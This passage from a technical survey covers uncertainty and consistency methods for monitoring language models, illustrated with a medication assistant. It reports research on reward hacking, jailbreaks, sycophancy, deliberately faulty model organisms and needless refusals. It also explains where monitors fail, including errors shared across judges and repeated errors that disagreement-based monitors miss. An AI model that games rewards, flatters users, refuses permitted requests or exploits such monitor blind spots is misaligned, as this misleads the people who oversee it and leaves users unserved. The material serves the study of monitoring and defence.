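$$\mathrm{BALD}(x) = H[p(y \mid x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\big[H[p(y \mid x, \theta)]\big]$$

Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, object that a label can reveal a great deal about the parameters without improving any prediction that matters. They replace the parameters with the label $y_*$ of a random target input $x_*$, drawn from a distribution $p_*$ of the inputs on which the model will be used. This gives the expected predictive information gain, or EPIG:

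$$\mathrm{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{p_*(x_*)\,p(y \mid x)}\big[H[p(y_* \mid x_*)] - H[p(y_* \mid x_*, x, y)]\big]$$

An example with four models shows the difference between BALD and EPIG. Each model is certain which of drugs A and B pharmacists prefer, and certain whether the right dose of drug D is 500 mg or 5,000 mg. Each of the four possible combinations is held by one model. The target question is whether 5,000 mg of drug D is an overdose. Asking a pharmacist "A or B?" has a BALD score of 1 bit because the answer would rule out half the models. Its EPIG is zero because the remaining two models would still disagree about the overdose. Asking for the right dose of drug D scores 1 bit on both measures.

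EPIG can never exceed BALD. Once the parameters are fixed, the labels $y$ and $y_*$ are independent, so the chain rule for mutual information gives

$$I(y;\theta) = I(y;y_*) + I(y;\theta \mid y_*)$$

When we average over target inputs, the left side is BALD and the first term on the right is EPIG. The last term, which cannot be negative, is the information about the parameters that would remain if we already knew the answer to the target question. For "A or B?", it is the full one bit.

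The gap has no upper limit. Bickford Smith and colleagues consider a model used to predict a smooth curve only between 0 and 1. They place $M$ measurements at the distant points $M, 2M, \dots, M^2$. As $M$ grows, each measurement contributes about half a bit of information about the curve, so BALD goes to infinity, while the information gained about any point between 0 and 1 goes to zero.

EPIG can be computed from the members' predictions, without retraining the model for each possible label. For each member, the algorithm multiplies the probabilities of the candidate label and the target label, then averages the products over the members. It compares this joint distribution with the one that would result if the two labels were independent. In classification, the amount of computation grows with the number of members times the number of target inputs, whereas for BALD it grows with the number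 of members alone.

In the experiments, EPIG's advantage over BALD was largest when much of the data was irrelevant. The simplest test was to sort points on a plane into two classes, with a pool of 100,000 unlabelled points and a budget of 50 labels. Over 100 runs, EPIG did well, but BALD did worse than choosing points at random because it kept picking extreme points that the model would rarely have to classify.

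Another test required telling handwritten 1s from 7s, but the pool contained all ten digits in equal numbers, so 80% of the images were irrelevant. With 300 labels, EPIG clearly beat both BALD and random choice. It kept most of this advantage with target inputs drawn from the pool, without any knowledge of the real target. On three standard datasets of telescope readings, satellite images and speech, it sometimes beat BALD and sometimes matched it.

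The idea predates its current name, and *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces it to 1992 work by David MacKay. *Causal-EPIG* (2025) applies it to estimating how much a treatment's effect varies from person to person.

### From choosing labels to raising alarms

The practice of stating which prediction matters before measuring disagreement carries over to monitoring. For a monitor, that prediction is whether the current case is harmful. The simplest adaptation is to compute the ensemble's mutual information from the members' harm probabilities alone. For the three judges, this gives 0.001 bits for reply 1 and 0.34 bits for reply 2.

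EPIG itself is better suited to deciding what to check after an alarm. Let $x$ be a possible check, such as a blood test or looking up the maximum dose, and let $y_*$ be the verdict on this patient's safety. A check scores highly if its result is likely to change the verdict. *When, Where, How* (2026) makes a similar calculation for pretrained models that learn from a table of examples in their input. The method adds a candidate example with each of its possible labels and measures how the target prediction changes. The score is zero exactly when no possible label would change that prediction. This could also work with a language model as judge, by adding each possible test result to the prompt, provided the judge responds sensibly to the results.

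Using EPIG directly as an alarm would be a mistake because it averages over target inputs. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and a disagreement affects only the verdicts on those requests, its EPIG is at most 0.001 bits, even if the disagreement concerns a lethal dose. The target distribution must therefore over-represent dangerous cases.

Bickford Smith and colleagues describe a way to do this when the pool contains the classes in the wrong proportions. They weight each input using the model's own predictions. Suppose the average harm probability is 0.001 and the operator wants half of the target cases to be dangerous. A case with a harm probability of 0.60 then gets about 300 times the average weight. But a dangerous case that every member scores as safe gets only half the average weight, so the correction does not address errors that the members share.

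Active learning also tolerates mistakes that a monitor cannot. It needs only a rough ranking of the pool, and picking a useless example wastes only one label. A monitor must decide every case, and a miss may injure someone. If all members are certain that a reply recommends an overdose, active learning rightly skips the case because the models would learn nothing from its label, but a monitor should raise an alarm.

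Both formulas also assume that the model would update on a new label exactly as probability theory prescribes, but large neural networks do not. Bickford Smith, Foster and Rainforth (2024), in *Making Better Use of Unlabelled Data in Bayesian Active Learning*, trained several kinds of model on 10 images of digits and then on 10,000. With only 10 images, much of the uncertainty measured as irreducible in an ensemble of separately trained networks disappeared with more data. A low score for missing knowledge can therefore underestimate how much the ensemble could learn. The paper also found that EPIG still helped at a larger scale, when sorting photographs into eleven broad classes.

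### The noisy TV

Harmless randomness causes a similar problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. When rewards are rare, engineers often add a bonus for observations the agent failed to predict, so that it explores new places. But an agent that finds a television showing static can collect this bonus forever, because it never learns to predict the next frame. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) dates this "noisy TV problem" to 1991 work by Jürgen Schmidhuber. In the same way, a model's free choice of wording can mislead a monitor that looks for surprising or varied output.

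One solution is to ignore changes that the agent does not control and that do not affect it. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, want the bonus to depend on things the agent controls and on things outside its control that affect it, such as another driver's car, but not on things like leaves moving in the wind. They train a network to infer which action the agent took from the observations before and after it. Tracking the leaves does not help with this task, because they reveal nothing about the action. A second network predicts the features that the first one learns, and its prediction error becomes the bonus.

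This method fails if the agent can trigger random observations. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), an agent in a maze could change the channel of a television, which then showed something random. The television drastically slowed learning, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

When the next observation is random, as with the remote control, each member of an ensemble eventually learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Prediction error stays high because no single outcome matches the average, but the members agree, so the bonus based on their disagreement disappears. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta tested this with handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by a 0, while a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. Disagreement fell to almost zero for both, but prediction error remained higher for the 1s. Disagreement also worked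 better than prediction error in a maze with a television and remote control.

A later comparison supports the ensemble but shows that noise still affects it. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) used a simple simulation of a car in a valley. The noisy version added an action that froze the car and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers. The table shows how many of 100 combinations of position and speed the agent visited, averaged over five runs. The last row is the paper's own method, which rewards improvement in prediction rather than prediction error.

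| Source of the bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| Prediction error on features the agent can affect | 90.9 | 12.8 |
| Improvement in prediction | 76.5 | 67.0 |

The third method's six-point lead under noise is small compared with the variation between its runs, and without noise it explored less than the ensemble. The second method's collapse is much clearer.

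For the medication monitor, "what the model can affect" would be a poor definition of what matters. It would include the assistant's wording, which is a nuisance factor fully under its control, and exclude the patient's kidney function, which the assistant can't affect but which can turn a normal dose into an overdose. Ensemble disagreement doesn't rely on this definition, but it becomes insensitive to noise only after the ensemble's members have trained on enough of it. Training the judges on many phrasings of the same advice, all with the same harm label, should therefore reduce their disagreement about wording.

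### Errors that every reward model shares

Developers train language models by rewarding outputs that a reward model scores highly. The language model may then learn to exploit mistakes in the scores, which is called reward hacking. Using an ensemble of reward models makes this harder, because an output has to get mistakenly high scores from several of them at once. In one of the small simulated environments in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, combining five reward models removed the failures caused by spuriously high scores.

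*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) compared reward model ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model and differed only in the final stage of training. Both kinds of ensemble beat a single reward model, and the separately pretrained ones did better. Neither kind eliminated reward hacking, because in some cases every member made a similar error.

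*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) separates two kinds of shared error. We can write judge $i$'s score for reply $r$ to prompt $x$ as

$$s_i(x,r) = q(x,r) + b(x) + c(x,r) + e_i(x,r)$$

where $q$ is the true value, $b$ is a shared error that is the same for every reply to the prompt, $c$ is a shared error that depends on the reply, and $e_i$ is the judge's own error. Averaging many judges shrinks $e_i$ but leaves $b$ and $c$ untouched. When the task is to pick the best of several replies to one prompt, $b$ makes no difference, because it raises or lowers them all equally. The error $c$ can still make a bad reply win.

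Errors shared by all the judges affect a monitor more than a ranking of replies, because the monitor applies one threshold to all prompts. If every judge overestimates the risk of any advice about children's medicines, the ranking of replies to a parent's question stays the same, but the monitor raises false alarms on all of them. We cannot detect $b$ or $c$ from disagreement between the judges, because both cancel when we subtract one judge's score from another's.

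### How many judges a panel is worth

Operators often hope that language models from different companies will make different mistakes. If $n$ judges have errors with an average pairwise correlation of $\bar\rho$, their average is about as reliable as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

judges with independent errors. However many judges we add, this number stays below $1/\bar\rho$.

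In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. They were unanimous on 319 questions and wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The panel scored 72.0% and the best single judge 71.8%, though finding the best judge requires labelled answers. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

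Some of these questions were ambiguous, so a judge that disagreed with the human majority was not always wrong. But ambiguity does not fully explain the result, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 on the 179 questions where at least 80% of the people agreed.

More capable judges can share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked panels of judges which of two responses was better. The table gives their results on 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences. The open-weight models are small, and anyone can download them.

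| Panel | Error correlation | Effective judges | Average judge's accuracy | Majority's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 0.29 | 2.3 | 65% | 69% |
| Three Gemini models | 0.32 | 1.8 | 65% | 65% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.60 | 1.4 | 71% | 68% |
| All eleven | 0.25 | 3.1 | 67% | 71% |

The three models from different companies had the most correlated errors, and their majority vote was no better than their average member. Adding the small models helped because the two groups made different mistakes. However, with 300 pairs, a lead of two or three points could be due to chance.

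A correlation of 0.60 between judges' misses would greatly weaken a safety monitor. Suppose two judges each miss 10% of dangerous replies. If their misses were independent, 1% of dangerous replies would get past both judges, but with a correlation of 0.60, 6.4% would.

The effective number of judges measures independence rather than quality. On a general set of 400 pairs, a panel of ten open-weight judges (five models with two prompts each) was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right only 60% of the time. The panel of GPT, Claude and Grok was equivalent to 1.4 independent judges and was right 93% of the time.

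Hossain and colleagues found that the average correlation can also fall while a panel gets worse, when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges with the same weakness. It then helps to count how many judges outside the group support a verdict, whereas if the whole panel shares errors, it helps to discount agreement between correlated judges. No rule they tested was best in both cases, so they recommend using a small set of trusted labels to choose one. For the medication monitor, that set has to include tenfold overdoses, because judges that all overlook a misplaced zero may look reliable on ordinary replies.

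## Checking consistency when the input is changed

A consistency check edits the case and compares the answers before and after, whereas repeated sampling and ensembles collect more answers to the same case. The engineer writing the check must state in advance how, if at all, each edit should change the answer, so a pharmacist can read the assumptions about what is relevant and object to them.

Must-ignore edits should not change the answer. For the medication assistant, they include rewording the patient description, reordering its facts, and adding that the patient enjoys gardening. Edits that should change the answer are must-react edits, such as turning "no kidney disease" into "kidney disease", replacing an adult with a child, or asking the assistant to confirm 5,000 mg instead of 500 mg.

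Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, write both kinds as one rule:

$$\text{if } R(x, x') \text{ holds, then } T\big(f(x), f(x')\big) \text{ must hold}$$

Here $f$ is the model, $R$ is a relation between the original input $x$ and the edited input $x'$, and $T$ is a relation that the right answers must satisfy whenever $R$ holds. The same form works for three or more inputs. For a rewording, $R$ is "same patient, same question" and $T$ is "same dose". For the kidney edit, $T$ is "the second dose is lower". A violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, even if nobody knows the right dose, but it doesn't show which one.

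### A score with two parts

A model that ignores its input will pass any test that uses only must-ignore edits. An assistant that replies "500 mg of drug D" to every message would pass, and so would a monitor that gives every input the same score.

A better score counts both kinds of failure. Suppose we make $N$ must-ignore edits, of which $u$ wrongly change the answer, and $M$ must-react edits, of which $v$ fail to change it as they should. The score is

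$$S = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{u}{N} + \frac{v}{M}\right)$$

In this example, a healthy adult needs 500 mg of drug D. The four must-ignore edits are two rewordings, a reordering and the remark about gardening. Two of the four must-react edits give the patient kidney disease and make the patient a child, and the dose should fall in both cases. The third adds an allergy to drug D, so the assistant should not recommend it. The fourth asks whether 5,000 mg, rather than 500 mg, is the right dose, and the answers to the two versions can't both be yes. The table shows five invented assistants.

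| Assistant | Must-ignore failures | Must-react failures | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows every dose | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 |
| Always replies "500 mg", and "yes" when asked to confirm a dose | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0.50 |
| Guesses afresh each time | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.63 |
| Knows only the dose for healthy adults | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.25 |
| Multiplies every dose by ten | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 |

The last two rows show how the score can go wrong. The assistant that has only the dose for healthy adults gives this patient the right answer, but it lacks information about children and kidney disease, which raises the score and may cause a false alarm. The assistant that multiplies every dose by ten passes every check because its doses fall when they should. Checking for exact doses would catch this error, but the engineer would need to know those doses already.

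Editing the proposed answer avoids the false alarm because the patient stays the same. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) introduces MetaQA, a detector that uses such edits. A model answers a question, writes rewordings and negations of its answer, and judges separately whether each is true. A judgment scores 1 if it contradicts the original answer (by rejecting a rewording or accepting a negation), 0 if it agrees, and 0.5 if the model is "not sure". MetaQA averages the scores and raises an alarm if the average reaches 0.5. On three sets of questions answered by GPT-4o, about 70% of the answers it flagged were wrong, but it caught only about half of all the wrong answers.

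MetaQA takes a single average over all edits, so its score depends on the mix of rewordings and negations. A model that answers yes to everything scores 0.5 with equal numbers of each, but 0.2 with eight rewordings and two negations. $S$ averages each kind separately, which keeps the score at 0.5 in both cases.

Negation tests need their own control, because a model may react to an extra word without using its meaning. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) tested whether the internal representations of 16 models stayed consistent when they reversed a statement's meaning, then replaced the negation word with a meaningless marker. The replacement lowered scores for models with aligned representations but not for models without robust internal calibration, which suggests that the second group had made little use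 of the negation word's meaning.

### Asking again and asking differently

The natural baseline is to ask the same question again. In *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), Manakul, Liusie and Gales had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and labelled their 1,908 sentences by hand. They drew 20 more passages from each prompt and asked a language model whether each new passage supported each original sentence. Each sentence's score is the share of "no" answers.

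SelfCheckGPT detected inaccurate sentences with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.93, compared with 0.88 for the best score based on GPT-3's own token probabilities. This area is roughly the share of flagged sentences that are in fact inaccurate, averaged over thresholds. Random guessing would have scored 0.73, because 73% of the sentences contained mistakes. On the harder task of finding major errors in passages that were not wholly invented, SelfCheckGPT scored 0.53, while random guessing would have scored 0.30.

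Repeating a question cannot expose a mistake that the model makes every time. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *SAC3* that ChatGPT repeatedly denied that 3691 is prime, but answered correctly when asked whether its only factors were itself and one. Their method collects answers to ten rephrasings and compares each question-answer pair with the original pair. The comparison has to include the questions because "yes" to "Is it prime?" agrees with "no" to "Does it have factors other than itself and one?"

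On questions about prime numbers, rephrasing raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.99, but this set makes the task look easier than it is. The right answer was always "yes" and the wrong answer always "no", so an alarm on every "no" would have caught every wrong answer without false alarms. On two sets of open-ended questions, rephrasing raised the AUROC less, from 0.74 to 0.81 and from 0.71 to 0.77.

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, combine rephrasing with semantic entropy. They write three paraphrases of a question, sample eight answers to each, group all 24 answers by meaning and compute the entropy of the groups. Suppose the medication assistant always answers 500 mg to two of the paraphrases and 5,000 mg to the third. The answers to any one paraphrase have an entropy of zero, but the pooled answers have an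 entropy of 0.64 nats.

Tong and colleagues also changed how answers are grouped, combining exact matches, embeddings and entailment, and this contributed more to the improvement than the paraphrases did. With Llama3-8B on SQuAD questions given without their supporting passages, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.77. Adding only the paraphrases lowered it to 0.75, changing only the grouping raised it to 0.80, and doing both gave 0.81. Paraphrasing helped more with Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, where the new grouping alone reached 0.83 and the combination 0.89. Each test used only 500 questions, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little.

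### Rules of logic

Fluri and colleagues wanted checks that work when people can't judge individual answers. They first tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human. Rotating or reflecting a position without pawns or castling doesn't change who is winning. Leela rates positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. In 0.09% of 200,000 such positions, rotating or reflecting the board changed the rating by more than 0.5, so at least one rating in each of those cases was badly wrong.

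They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to forecast future events. The probabilities of an event and its negation should sum to one, and paraphrases should get the same forecast. Forecasts of quantities that can move in only one direction, such as the number of people who have climbed Everest, should move only in that direction. Conditional probabilities should obey Bayes' rule. The table shows how often violations exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column gives the results when they prompted GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both together.

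| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with opposite question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| One direction only | 42.0% | 16.0% | Not tested |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

Fluri and colleagues asked identical questions four times and estimated that randomness explained less than 20% of the strong paraphrase violations. Any monitor that compares answers before and after an edit needs the same baseline, because otherwise it will count sampling noise as an effect of the edit.

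A similar check suits decisions about individuals. For 78 of 1,560 suspects, GPT-3.5-turbo denied bail but would have granted it if their criminal records had been worse. A comparable medical error would be an assistant raising the dose as kidney function declines.

A simple difference between probabilities is a poor measure of how bad a violation is. Suppose the assistant gives a probability of 0.5 that a dose is safe and 0.6 that it is unsafe. For another dose it gives 0.89 and 0.01. Both pairs miss a total of one by 0.1, but the second could mean confusing an 11% risk with a 1% risk. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, instead measure the profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading against the forecasts. For an event with probability $p$ and its negation with probability $q$, this is

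$$V = -2\ln\!\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}\right)$$

The metric is zero when $p + q = 1$. The first pair scores 0.010 and the second 0.057, so by this metric the violation near zero risk is more than five times worse.

Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters built from eight language models against ten logical rules. Forecasters with fewer violations tended to be more accurate. The correlation was above 0.9 for some rules, but others provided little signal. These correlations are across forecasters, whereas a monitor has to identify which of one model's answers are wrong, and a rule that ranks forecasters well may do that poorly.

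### Refusals across 10,000 paraphrases

Consistency checks also apply to refusals. A model that explains how to kill a Python process but refuses when the user writes "terminate" is reacting to the wording. *When Safety Blocks Sense* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) measures this with a dataset called ParaGuard, which has five variants of each of 2,000 prompts from three collections used to study needless refusals.

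Three automatic filters were meant to select variants that kept the original prompt's intent but changed its wording. Each variant needed an embedding similarity to the original of at least 0.60, a character overlap of at most 0.90, and a combined score from three safety classifiers between 0.30 and 0.70. That score range selects prompts that look borderline, so some refusals may have been reasonable.

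For each refused prompt, Anonto and colleagues find the five most similar prompts that the model accepted. They compare the refused prompt with each neighbour by

$$0.4 \times \text{drift} + 0.1 \times \text{probability shift} + 0.5 \times \text{perplexity contrast}$$

Drift is the average distance between the embeddings of tokens in the same position in the two prompts. Probability shift is the average difference between the probabilities the model gives those tokens. Perplexity contrast is the scaled difference in how improbable the two prompts are under the model. A prompt's Confusion Index is the average over its neighbours. The Confusion Rate is the share of refusals with an index of at least 0.75, and Confusion Depth is the standard deviation of the index.

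| Model | Prompts refused | Mean Confusion Index | Confusion Rate | Confusion Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.1% | 0.028 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 0.737 | 40.9% | 0.038 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.7% | 0.670 | 0.4% | 0.034 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.8% | 0.695 | 6.1% | 0.033 |
| o3 | 8.2% | 0.743 | 29.7% | 0.030 |

Mistral and Qwen 3 refused equally often but had very different Confusion Rates, and Anonto and colleagues conclude that refusal rates don't show how sensibly a model refuses. But the two models differ by only 0.067 on the index itself. The threshold of 0.75 is near the top of the models' averages, so small shifts in the index produce large changes in the Confusion Rate.

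The index's definition is also questionable. The index rises when the model processes the refused and accepted prompts differently, as it should if their meanings differ. Moving a clause to the front of a sentence also raises the drift, because the tokens no longer line up. A model that refuses everything has no accepted neighbours to compare. A simpler measure would be the share of paraphrase groups in which the model accepts some versions and refuses others.

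For Mistral 7B, confusion seemed most common when refusals were least justified. Among low-risk variants that stayed close to the original, about 19 of 32 refusals (59%) exceeded the threshold, compared with about 5 of 18 (28%) among reworded variants that sounded risky. These samples are small, so the pattern needs a larger test.

### When a paraphrase changes the meaning

If a paraphrase changes the right answer, a consistency check can count a correct response as a violation. This happens easily in medicine, where dropping "no" from "no kidney disease" or writing 50 mg for 5 mg barely changes the text. ParaGuard's similarity limit of 0.60 would not reliably catch such edits, because Hoche and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.91 between answers with contradictory facts.

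Even a small share of bad paraphrases matters when a monitor uses many paraphrases per case. If 5% of paraphrases change the right answer and the monitor uses ten per case, about 40% of cases contain at least one that does. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever the assistant's answer changes would then flag many cases in which the assistant responded correctly.

Zhang and colleagues ask a language model whether each rephrased question is equivalent to the original and discard those that are not. Paleka and colleagues use another model call to reject questions that lack the intended logical relation. Fluri and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand but warn that some inaccurate ones may remain. The filtering model should preferably differ from the model under test, because the tested model might misread both versions in the same way.

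For the medication assistant, an engineer can add a stricter test in which a program extracts the drug, dose, unit, age, weight, allergies and negated conditions from both versions and rejects the paraphrase if any field differs. To measure what still gets through, the engineer can plant edits known to change the dose. If the test catches all of 200 representative planted edits, its miss rate on edits of that kind is probably below 1.5%.

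Must-react edits, which are meant to change the answer, also need checking. Changing a patient's weight from 70 kg to 72 kg may not alter the dose, and an assistant that rightly keeps its answer would then fail the test. But a very strict filter keeps only trivial rewordings, which are the least likely to expose a mistake.

### Training the model to be consistent

If irrelevant wording changes a model's answers, one remedy is to train the model to ignore that wording. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) recorded a model's response to a clean prompt, added an irrelevant cue to the prompt, such as a user's preference for a wrong answer, and trained the model to respond as before. One version of the method trains the model to reproduce its original output text, and the other trains it to reproduce its original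 internal activations on the part that the two prompts share.

Both versions reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. They differed more on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. After output training, jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 5.7% of the time on average, but the model answered only 75.5% of harmless requests that looked suspicious. After activation training, jailbreaks succeeded 38.1% of the time and the model answered 88.3% of those harmless requests.

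Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the model behaves well on the clean prompt. For the jailbreak training, they kept only cases in which the model had refused the clean request, because training on the others could have made it consistently unsafe. They also warn that a model may learn to ignore too much. A medication assistant trained to disregard users' opinions might also disregard "I think I'm allergic to this". Only testing with an edit that the model must react to would reveal this problem.

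In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute examined what consistency training does to models that already behave badly. They tested seven consistency methods on 108 "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a particular fault. The table shows the average percentage-point change in how often the fault appeared after the two kinds of training that Irpan and colleagues used. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that develops after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

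| Fault | Output training | Activation training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Reliance on a misleading shortcut | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

The other five methods train a model on answers it generates and, in most cases, selects or revises. They also tended to reduce reward hacking and emergent misalignment but increase sycophancy, and they had little overall effect on the shortcut. Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy persists because it is a stable behavior, whereas reward hacking takes many forms that are easily disrupted. They attribute the difference from Google DeepMind's result to their starting models, which often gave sycophantic answers to clean prompts.

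Agreement may not have caused all of these effects. Training models on one of their own answers per prompt, without any selection, reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points and left sycophancy almost unchanged. The increase in sycophancy occurred mainly in models without instruction tuning. For Llama 3.1, it averaged 19.8 points in the base models and was close to zero in the instruction-tuned ones, which are more like deployed assistants. In either case, Africa and Mani recommend testing for misalignment again after consistency training.

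Training that reduces an assistant's mistakes can also disable a monitor that relies on inconsistency. Suppose the assistant wavers between a right and a wrong dose on each of 1,000 questions. It gives one of the two answers 60% of the time, and this more frequent answer is right on 800 questions. Asking each question once would produce 440 wrong answers on average. Training the assistant to always give its more frequent answer would reduce this to 200. But the entropy on every question would fall from 0.67 nats to zero, so the monitor could no longer detect any of the remaining mistakes.

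Real training will rarely be so complete, and its effect on the signal may depend on the method. Irpan and colleagues suggest that output training encourages less varied responses than activation training does, though they base this on reading the models' responses to jailbreaks. An operator should therefore use cases with known answers to remeasure the monitor's detection rate after any consistency training.

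Keeping some edits out of the training also helps. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a forecaster's probabilities to satisfy particular logical rules, the forecaster became more consistent on those rules but not on others, and it did not become more accurate. For the medication assistant, the engineer could train on rewordings and use changes to the dose or patient only in the monitor.

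## Catching failures that show no disagreement

Consistency training can make a model's answers uniform, but many models give uniform answers without it. If all ten sampled replies mean the same thing, semantic entropy is zero, whether the medication assistant is repeating the correct 50 mg of drug A or a tenfold overdose. Better grouping removes harmless variation, so it doesn't help when the replies already agree.

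Drawing more samples helps only if the assistant sometimes gives another dose. Suppose it gives 500 mg with probability 99% and 50 mg with probability 1%. All ten samples will then be 500 mg about 90% of the time, and an operator would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing 50 mg at least once.

### Errors that repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model's default answer is wrong and 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning as it. In four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, semantic entropy separated other errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but the AUROC for self-consistent errors was only 0.36 to 0.54. The definition nearly guarantees a value near or below 0.5, because self-consistent errors have semantic entropy close to zero, while some right answers vary a little.

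Among nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. A monitor based on disagreement may therefore miss a growing share of errors as the operator moves to larger models.

Reasoning before answering has a similar effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off without changing their weights. If $n$ of the sampled answers to a question are wrong, and $n_a$ of those give the particular answer $a$, the chance that two wrong answers drawn at random coincide is

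$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

For example, if four wrong replies recommend 500 mg and a fifth recommends 5 mg, $C$ is $12/20 = 0.6$. Reasoning raised $C$ in all ten comparisons, including from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on a set of maths problems. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were correct fell from 37% to 14%. The models made fewer mistakes with reasoning, but their remaining wrong answers were more likely to match.

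*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how often a model's repeated answers agree but are wrong, using graduate-level science questions with four options. GPT-4.1, now an old model, gave the same answer in at least 80% of its 50 samples on 77% of the cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The data came from students who wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model version. In a smaller rerun with a recorded version, GPT-4.1 was again more consistent than the mini version but no more accurate. Ding also shuffled the options and found that part of the agreement came from a preference for certain positions. A consistency check that reorders the options can expose this kind of false agreement, but not agreement on a wrong fact that the model has learned.

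### How often the samples collapse into one group

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) measured how often ten sampled replies to a question form a single group on TruthfulQA, a set of 790 questions about common misconceptions. For instance, a model asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds replied all ten times that they pass through harmlessly. The replies formed a single group on 40% of questions when grouped by shared word pairs, and on 79% when grouped by embeddings. On the questions with a single group under the word-pair method, sampling-based scores had an AUROC of exactly 0.500, because every question had the same score. Token entropy, which measures uncertainty about each next token, reached 0.603.

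Liu attributes the collapse to the training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. On the first 200 questions, the single-cluster rate was 1.0% for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for the instruction-tuned version. Instruction-tuned models from other families had much lower rates: 5.5% for Llama 3.2 3B, 4.0% for Zephyr 7B, 1.0% for Mistral 7B and 0.5% for Tulu 3 8B. Instruction tuning can therefore cause collapse but often causes very little, so an operator has to measure the rate in the model they use.

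The rate also depends heavily on how the replies are grouped. When replies were grouped by embedding similarity, Mistral 7B's rate on 50 questions was 78% with a similarity threshold of 0.85 and 14% with a threshold of 0.90. Hoche and colleagues found that embeddings can rate contradictory answers as very similar, so a threshold of 0.85 may merge incompatible answers. Some of the collapse that Liu measured with embeddings may therefore come from the grouping rather than the model.

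Entailment models, the standard tool for semantic entropy, put all ten replies in one group on only 6% to 9% of 200 questions. Liu argues that they split paraphrases too readily. Semantic entropy still had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.51 with these models, so complete collapse into one group cannot be the main reason it failed there. Collapse was also less common when replies could be longer. In a test on 50 questions with Qwen3-14B, grouping by word pairs put all replies in one group on 32% of questions with a 40-token limit and 8% with a 200-token limit.

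Liu advises operators not to rely on sampling-based scores if more than 5% of questions produce a single cluster of replies. That rule is too simple, because a model that knows every answer would also give uniform replies. Operators also need to know how many of the uniform replies are wrong. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of two models on two question sets, in which the share of uniform replies that were wrong ranged from 14% to 44%.

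### Uniform refusals of harmful requests

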